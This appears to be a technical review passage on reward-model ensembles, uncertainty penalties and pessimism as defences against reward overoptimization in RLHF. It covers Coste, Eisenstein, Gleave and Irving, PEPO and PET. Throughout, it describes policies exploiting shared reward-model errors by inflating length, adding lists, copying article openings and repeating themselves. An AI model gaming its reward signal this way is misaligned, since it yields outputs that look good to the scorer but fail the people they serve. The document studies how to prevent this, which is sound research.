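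### The experiment

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, which used a gold reward model in place of human judges. The policy was a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the gold model had 7 billion. After training the policy to follow instructions, they had it write two responses to each prompt and used the gold model to pick the better one. They made two versions of the dataset, one with these labels unchanged and one with 25 percent of them flipped to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

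They then trained five reward models on the same 46,000 prompts with the same settings. All five started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, which set the initial weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the data. Most experiments used reward models with 44 million parameters, and others used 7 million or 1.3 billion.

The first optimization method was best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500. The second was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that raises the reward through many small updates to the policy. PPO usually includes a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward

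β log [π(a|q) / π_init(a|q)],

where π is the current policy, π_init is the starting model and β is the penalty's weight. It discourages the policy from moving far from the model that wrote the training responses.

With best-of-n sampling and the 44-million-parameter models, the ensembles improved the final gold score over the average for a single reward model by about 30 percent without label noise and about 75 percent with it. (The abstract reports up to 70 percent.) WCO and UWO showed no overoptimization, but mean optimization overoptimized with noisy labels.

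Not all of this gain comes from preventing a decline. With best-of-n sampling, Coste and colleagues found overoptimization hard to produce without label noise, yet ensembles still helped without it. A percentage gain is also hard to interpret because a reward learned from comparisons has no natural zero. Win rates are easier to interpret, and they give the percentage of prompts on which the gold model scored the ensemble's response above the response from a single reward model. The following results all use 25 percent label noise, with λ = 0.5 for UWO.

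| Optimization method and reward model size | Mean optimization | UWO |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million | 57.7 | 61.3 |
| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8 | 58.2 |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3 | 73.8 |
| PPO, 7 million | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| PPO, 1.3 billion | 56.2 | 63.1 |

The standard deviation across the five single models is about 1 point for best-of-n sampling and 3 to 4 points for PPO. In best-of-n sampling, averaging alone provides most of the improvement in win rate. The penalty matters more under PPO, where the mean of the smallest models barely beats a single model.

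Under PPO, WCO and UWO alone reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without a notable loss in performance. With a single reward model and noisy labels, preventing overoptimization required a weight twenty times as large, 0.2, which lowered the final gold score by keeping the policy too close to the starting model.

For the main PPO comparison, Coste and colleagues chose the KL weight that gave each method the best final performance. Developers without a gold model could not choose it this way. But this choice explains at most part of the result, because WCO and UWO matched or beat the average single model at every KL weight tested. UWO also worked with a range of λ values, and using five reward models instead of four helped little.

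With noisy labels, the variance among the reward models grew to about 2.5 times its initial value when PPO maximized their mean, but rose only about 20 percent under UWO with λ = 0.1. The small rise under UWO is unsurprising because UWO penalizes variance. The growth under mean optimization is more informative about the mechanism. The policy moved toward responses on which the models disagreed, as the selection argument predicts, even though nothing in that objective directly rewards disagreement.

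Sample answers also show what the gold score doesn't measure. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained with PPO against a single reward model named the right airport and then kept repeating that it was a major hub. The policy trained with UWO repeated itself less but placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city.

### One formula behind the three objectives

Coste and colleagues presented the three objectives as separate rules. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all of them from one formula. They treat the reward r of a response as uncertain, with a probability distribution p. For an ensemble, p can give each model's score the same probability. The derivation then imagines an adversary:

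1. The adversary replaces p with another distribution Q in order to lower the expected reward.
2. It pays a cost of β times the KL divergence of Q from p, so large changes are expensive.
3. Its best choice weights each possible reward in proportion to p(r) exp(−r/β), which shifts probability toward low rewards.
4. Adding the expected reward under this Q to the cost gives the pessimistic score, −β log E[exp(−r/β)], where E is the average under p.

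A larger β penalizes changes to the distribution more, so the score approaches the mean as β grows. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the lowest score, which gives WCO. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the score is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is UWO with λ = 1/(2β).

With β = 1, the corresponding λ is 0.5, as in the five-score example. The full formula gives B about 1.0, almost the same as UWO, but it gives A about 0.22, while UWO gives −1.68. The adversary can only shift probability among the models' scores, so the full formula never gives a value below the lowest score. UWO has no such limit, and its value for A is below A's lowest score of 0.

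The normal approximation fails for A because A's scores are skewed. A response with four scores of 2.4 and one of −3.6 would have the same mean and variance as A, so UWO would also give it −1.68. The full formula gives it about −2.0, because its outlier suggests that the response may be very bad, whereas A's outlier suggests that A may be very good.

Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal version as a default for small ensembles, which provide too little information about the distribution's shape. Even for normally distributed scores, a variance estimate from five models has a relative error of about 71 percent.

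They also suggest using the same β for the adversary and the KL penalty, so that λ needs no separate tuning. This does not match the settings that worked for Coste and colleagues, who used a λ of 0.1 or 0.5. A KL weight of 0.01 would imply a λ of 50. At that value, even B would fall to 0.8, below all of its scores, while the full formula with β = 0.01 would be nearly identical to WCO. Hahami and colleagues say that the two coefficients need not be equal, and that a freely chosen λ may compensate for poorly calibrated variances. Their paper contains no experiments, and it explains the form of the objectives better than the choice of λ.

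Calibration here means that the estimated uncertainty matches the size of the actual errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) aims for this without an ensemble. It trains one reward model to predict several quantiles of the reward and uses the width of the resulting interval as the uncertainty. It also offers guarantees on how often the interval contains the reward. Such guarantees normally hold only when new cases resemble the calibration data, and optimization can move the policy toward cases that don't.

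### The Bayesian objection

Uncertainty alone does not justify a penalty. If the five scores were samples from a correct posterior distribution, the best estimate of a response's expected reward would be their mean. Someone maximizing expected reward should then choose A over B. The rewards of responses chosen this way would not fall short of their estimates on average, because a correct posterior mean already accounts for the noise in the data. Ni and colleagues defend this neutral attitude for offline learning in general, and treat pessimism as a separate decision to prepare for bad cases.

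Hahami and colleagues also give a Bayesian derivation, which leads to a bonus rather than a penalty. They assume that a response with reward r is "optimal" with a probability proportional to exp(r/β), then average over the possible rewards. The resulting score is β log E[exp(r/β)], which is never below the mean. With β = 1, A gets about 4.4 and B still gets about 1.0. The bonus arises because the exponential gives a large weight to a small chance of a very high reward. Bayesian averaging of the reward itself would give neither a bonus nor a penalty.

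Work on Bayesian offline learning confirms that pessimism has to come from somewhere else. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) adds it by giving more weight to models that predict lower values. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) analyzes an algorithm that samples models from the posterior and uses no penalty. The algorithm's guarantee is weaker because it holds on average over the environments possible under the prior instead of in each one.

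The reply from robustness is that the ensemble is not a correct posterior. Five networks that differ by a fine-tuning seed are a rough approximation at best, and the optimizer looks for responses where their average is too high. The adversary in the derivation represents this distrust. If the correct distribution of the reward is Q instead of p, the definition of the pessimistic score implies that

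expected reward under Q ≥ pessimistic score − β × KL(Q‖p).

For A, suppose the score of 6 is a mistake and the four zeros are right. The KL divergence is then log(5/4), or about 0.22, and with β = 1 the bound is about 0, which is the true reward. The mean is 1.2. A developer who expects optimization to exploit errors in the ensemble's probabilities has reason to accept a lower estimate for this protection, but one who trusts those probabilities does not.

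The neutral approach is also less useful for a language model that answers once. Unlike the agent in the slot machine example, a policy trained by RLHF usually gets no reward signal after it responds, so it cannot learn that A was a mistake and give B instead.

The protection is limited because the adversary can only reweight the ensemble's scores. If all five models overestimate a response, no reweighting can lower its expected reward to the true value, so the bound does not apply.

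## When disagreement fails to reveal reward model error

An ensemble penalty helps only if the reward models disagree more about the responses they score wrongly. Gleave and Irving (2022) tested this in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, using human comparisons of summaries. Their reward models all started from the same pretrained language model, but each had its own randomly initialized final layer and was trained on a different random half of the comparisons.

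To measure errors, they needed known answers, so they built an artificial version of the task. They trained one reward model on all the human data, treated its predictions as the truth, and trained an ensemble on labels sampled from those predictions. The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error was 0.25 with 3 models and 0.36 with 42. The penalties that Lu and colleagues tested on dynamics models had correlations with error of 0.58 to 0.82, although the two papers measure error differently.

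Gleave and Irving used disagreement within an ensemble of reward models to choose which comparisons to label next. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than those trained on randomly chosen comparisons. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but its disagreement was a poor guide to error. Gleave and Irving suspect this is because the ensemble's members all started from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs little data because it stays close to the pretrained network, but this also keeps the members close to each other.

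These correlations come from ordinary summaries, but a penalty matters most for responses that optimization has selected. The variance among Coste et al.'s reward models rose when a policy maximized their mean reward, so disagreement can indicate that a policy is moving toward unfamiliar responses even if it is a poor guide to which ordinary responses have the largest errors. Disagreement can only do this where the models' errors differ.

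### Errors that all members share

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) directly tested the suspicion about pretraining. They pretrained five language models, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and model size. They could then compare pretrain ensembles, whose five members come from different pretraining runs, with fine-tune ensembles, whose five members share one run.

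The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For summarization at the largest size, 3 billion parameters, average accuracy was 71.4 percent with a standard deviation of 0.8. But when one model picked the best of n responses, models from other pretraining runs scored its choice much lower than it did, while models from the same run also tended to overrate it.

With best-of-n sampling, the summaries chosen by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat those of the starting policy 85.3 percent of the time. Choosing by the average score of an ensemble raised the win rate to 87.3 percent for a fine-tune ensemble and 90 percent for a pretrain ensemble, so different pretraining runs added more than different fine-tuning runs. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. A separate language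 model used as a judge also favored ensembles, but it found more cases in which further reinforcement learning made responses worse.

Even the members of pretrain ensembles shared errors. In the data for a helpful assistant, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected responses contained lists. After reinforcement learning against a pretrain ensemble, about 50 percent of responses did, and training against three of its five members individually had the same effect. In summarization, training against an ensemble roughly doubled the length of summaries, and training against any single member also made them much longer. In a task that rewarded factual consistency, training against any member produced shorter summaries with fewer numbers.

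Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles give useful uncertainty estimates near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate uncertainty far from the training data. In the summarization data, for example, preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones. Every reward model in the ensemble can learn this pattern and extend it to lengths that no human judged. The policies in this analysis maximized the ensemble's mean reward. Using the minimum instead might have limited the policies' use of lists if two of the five reward models valued lists less, but it could not have stopped an error that all five made to the same degree.

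In the earlier example with five reward models, A had one high score and B had consistent scores near 1. Suppose every model gives a third response, C, a score of 2, but C's true reward is 0. C's mean, WCO and UWO scores are all 2, so all three rules choose it. Increasing λ widens C's lead, because it lowers the UWO scores of A and B but not C's. C leads A by 0.8 when λ is 0 and by 3.68 when λ is 0.5.

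Afrin and Shihab express the problem in terms of variances. Let each of J models have an error c + u, where c is the same for all models and u is its own independent part. Then

variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

The shared error does not appear in the second formula, which gives the disagreement. For five models with Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.25, the error variance is 1.05 and the disagreement is 0.2. With no shared error and Var(u) = 4, the error variance is lower, at 0.8, but the disagreement is 3.2. Someone who trusted the ensemble with less disagreement would therefore choose the one with the higher error variance.

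No formula can recover the shared error c from the scores. If we lower every response's true reward by some amount and raise every model's error by the same amount, the scores stay the same. For example, five scores of 2 are equally consistent with a true reward of 2 and no error, or a true reward of 0 and a shared error of 2.

In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, averaging four models reduced the error variance only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent models would. The true number may be higher, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and the calculation counts that judge's own mistakes as errors the models share.

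### The free constant in preference scores

The models in an ensemble can also give different scores even when they agree on how responses compare, because each model's scores for a prompt can include a different arbitrary constant. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that these constants can make both the minimum and the median score meaningless. The mean is safe for choosing among responses to one prompt, because the constants shift every response's mean score by the same amount.

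A variance penalty is unsafe because adding a constant to one reward model's scores can change which response the penalty favors, even though it doesn't change that model's predictions about which response people prefer. Suppose two models give response P the scores 1 and 1, and response Q the scores 0 and 2. Both responses have a mean of 1, but their variances are 0 and 1, so the penalty favors P. If we add 2 to both of the first model's scores, P has scores of 3 and 1, Q has scores of 2 and 2, and the penalty favors Q.

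Eisenstein and colleagues remove this freedom by adding a term to the training loss,

η × [r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻)]²,

where y⁺ is the preferred response to prompt x, y⁻ is the rejected one and η is a small positive number. A model that adds a constant to both scores now pays for it, so each pair's scores settle around zero. On new prompts, the scores are comparable only to the extent that the networks generalize this centering in the same way.

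### Why results for the minimum differ

Even with this correction, Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum generally inferior to the other ways of combining scores, whereas Coste and colleagues had success with it. The two papers differ in several respects that could explain this:

- **Labels.** Coste et al.'s gold model both supplied the labels and judged the results. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for summarization and the assistant task, and other models as judges.
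- **Reward model size.** Coste and colleagues used models with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, compared with 220 million to 3 billion in the later paper. Smaller models may have larger individual errors, which a minimum can catch. In fact, the conservative rules came out slightly ahead of the mean at Eisenstein et al.'s smaller sizes on summarization.
- **Amount of optimization.** Coste and colleagues chose among as many as 12,500 responses, while Eisenstein and colleagues chose among at most 64. By the usual formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, these correspond to KL divergences of about 8.4 and 3.2. A wider search finds more extreme errors, so a penalty has more to correct.
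- **Reinforcement learning.** Coste and colleagues followed the scores during a training run of fixed length. Eisenstein and colleagues trained roughly to convergence at each of several KL weights, which gives a policy more time to find shared errors.

No experiment varies these factors one at a time. The conflict is also smaller than it appears, because averaging alone provided most of Coste et al.'s gain in win rate with best-of-n sampling.

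Afrin and Shihab compared the rules on math problems with known answers. Five reward models scored 32 candidate solutions to each of 120 problems, and 44 of the problems had at least one correct candidate. The minimum and an uncertainty penalty each picked a correct solution 13 times, the mean 12 times and the best single model 9 times. With so few correct solutions available, the test could have missed a moderate advantage for pessimism.

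### When the labels are biased

A penalty for epistemic uncertainty is meant to address errors caused by scarce data, but errors in the labels can persist however much data there is. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and produced a policy that copied the opening sentences of each article. Its researchers thought that labelers under time pressure had favored copying because it was a quick sign of accuracy.

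Suppose a good summary has a true reward 1 point higher than a copied one, but labelers judge as if copying added 2 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of preference labels, they prefer the copy with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73 percent. With enough comparisons, every reward model will score the copy 1 point higher. The models will agree more as the data grow, so the disagreement penalty on this error will shrink toward zero.

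The random flips in Coste et al.'s experiment do not have this effect. If 25 percent of labels are flipped at random, the better response still wins 75 percent of its comparisons. More data would let a reward model recover the right ranking, and until then different models may fit the noise differently. An ensemble's success with random noise is therefore weak evidence that it can handle human bias.

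The same limit applies to formal guarantees. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that pessimism works for preference data under three main assumptions. The true reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the comparisons cover the features of the best policy's responses, and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward. Their method has three steps:

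1. It fits the weights θ̂ that make the observed labels most likely.
2. It builds a region around θ̂ that contains the true weights with high probability. The region is wide in directions in which the compared responses rarely differed.
3. It chooses the policy with the highest value under the worst weights in that region.

In the simplest case, step 3 amounts to maximizing

θ̂ · (φ − v) − f × ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ − v)‖,

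where φ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, f is the radius of the region and Σ records how much the compared responses differed in each feature. For example, suppose a policy relies on one unit of a feature that varies independently of the others. If compared responses differed by one unit of it in a quarter of cases, the penalty is 2f. If they did so in 1 percent of cases, the penalty is 10f. The fixed reference vector v prevents the method from penalizing uncertainty about the overall level of the rewards, which comparisons cannot determine.

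The resulting policy's loss shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues construct a four-option problem where choosing by θ̂ alone loses at least 0.1 on average, no matter how many comparisons there are. This is a strong case for pessimism when some options rarely appear in the data.

But if labelers follow the true reward plus a bias, and the features can express both, the theorem applies to that sum and guarantees a policy that is nearly optimal by the labelers' biased standard. Zhu and colleagues also note that their algorithm may not be directly usable with a neural network reward model. For that case they suggest approximations, including regularization that keeps the policy near its starting point.

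### Making the ensemble more diverse

Pretraining several language models is expensive. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) try to build a diverse ensemble from one pretrained model. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices that modify them. Each ensemble member has its own matrices.

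One way to keep the ensemble members apart is to stack their weight matrices and encourage a high nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) relative to the stacked matrix's overall size. If two members each have a single row of length 1, this ratio is 1 when the rows are identical and about 1.41 when they are perpendicular. The term makes the weights differ, but this does not ensure that the scores differ. EDAC's diversity term is more direct because it acts on how the value estimates change with the action.

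With a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 68.5 percent for one fully fine-tuned reward model, 71.0 percent for an ordinary LoRA ensemble, and 72.0 percent for the diverse one. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.515 to 0.485, which is still very large. Because this gap concerns the ensemble's average prediction, it does not show whether disagreement among its members tracks error.

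A more relevant test tracked uncertainty as policies moved away from the starting model. The ordinary ensemble's uncertainty rose quickly at first, which made good responses hard to distinguish from overoptimized ones. The diverse ensemble's uncertainty rose more gradually. Maximizing the diverse ensemble's mean reward still led to overoptimization, but subtracting an uncertainty penalty eliminated it. However, in this summarization experiment, Zhai and colleagues replaced the human labels with labels from the gold model that judged the results, so labeler bias could not arise. The ensemble members also shared a pretrained model, similar to the weight-sharing ensembles in offline learning that used less compute but failed on harder tasks.

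Training each ensemble member on separate data is another way to make their errors differ. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* does this with PEPO, an ensemble that splits the comparisons among its members. Before taking the minimum, PEPO subtracts an average implied reward for the prompt from each member's scores, which removes the free constant.

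Its guarantee assumes Bradley–Terry labels from the true reward and a finite set of prompts and responses, with no generalization from one to another. With |X| prompts, |A| responses and an allowed failure probability of δ, the theorem uses about 3.5 × log(|X||A|²/δ) ensemble members. For 1,000 prompts, 100 responses and δ = 0.05, that is 67. The experiments needed only two or three, and on two of the models, adding more made results worse because each member had less data.

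On a benchmark of general instructions, ordinary direct preference optimization improved for a few epochs and then declined, while PEPO's win rate rose and leveled off. At its best epoch, PEPO beat the starting Llama model 76.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.7 percent for the better of two other pessimistic methods. These results support PEPO in practice, but the theorem does not cover errors that come from a shared pretrained model, because it assumes a setting without generalization, where the ensemble members cannot all extend the same pattern too far.

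### Lowering scores without an ensemble

Another repair does not rely on disagreement. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it to minimize

(average score of its best-of-n responses − average score of reference responses) + β × prediction loss.

In each round, a language model writes 64 responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. Training then lowers the highest-scoring response's score relative to a reference response's, while the last term keeps the reward model consistent with the human comparisons. The free constant cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. This method, called PET, can also lower a score that every member of an ensemble would inflate, such as C's, if the comparisons don't support that score.

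Xu and colleagues then trained policies with PPO on a summarization task. A language model judged how often the summaries beat human-written ones:

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| PET | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, optimizing the ordinary reward model ruined the policy, while the PET policy did well despite moving far from the starting model. But its win rate was only 0.6 points higher than that of the usual method, an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, so on this task PET could replace the KL penalty without clearly improving on it. The conference abstract, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF* (2025), adds that PET greatly reduced the reward model's bias toward long responses, one of the shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues had found.

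The guarantee for PET assumes that the reward model's class contains the true reward, that the labels come from that reward, and that the data cover the policy used for comparison. If labelers favor length or copying, lowering the scores of long or copied responses makes the model predict their labels worse, so minimizing the prediction loss tends to preserve the bias.

### Checking scores against outside evidence

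Scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the reward models share, so Afrin and Shihab propose comparing the scores with a separate measure of quality, which they call an anchor, such as a math answer key or a judge from another model family. But noise in the anchor looks exactly like a shared error. If two anchors have errors that are independent of each other and of the reward models' errors, this noise averages out in the covariance between the errors estimated with each anchor.

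This is the only one of the four repairs that can detect labeler bias, and only if the anchors do not have the same bias. It measures the shared error but does not correct it. It also needs a lot of data. With 80 pairs of math solutions, Afrin and Shihab's bound on the error was too loose to be informative, and they estimate that a useful bound would take about 100,000 pairs.

Independent anchors are hardest to find for open-ended tasks, which have no answer key. Afrin and Shihab used two judges from different model families, whose scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.
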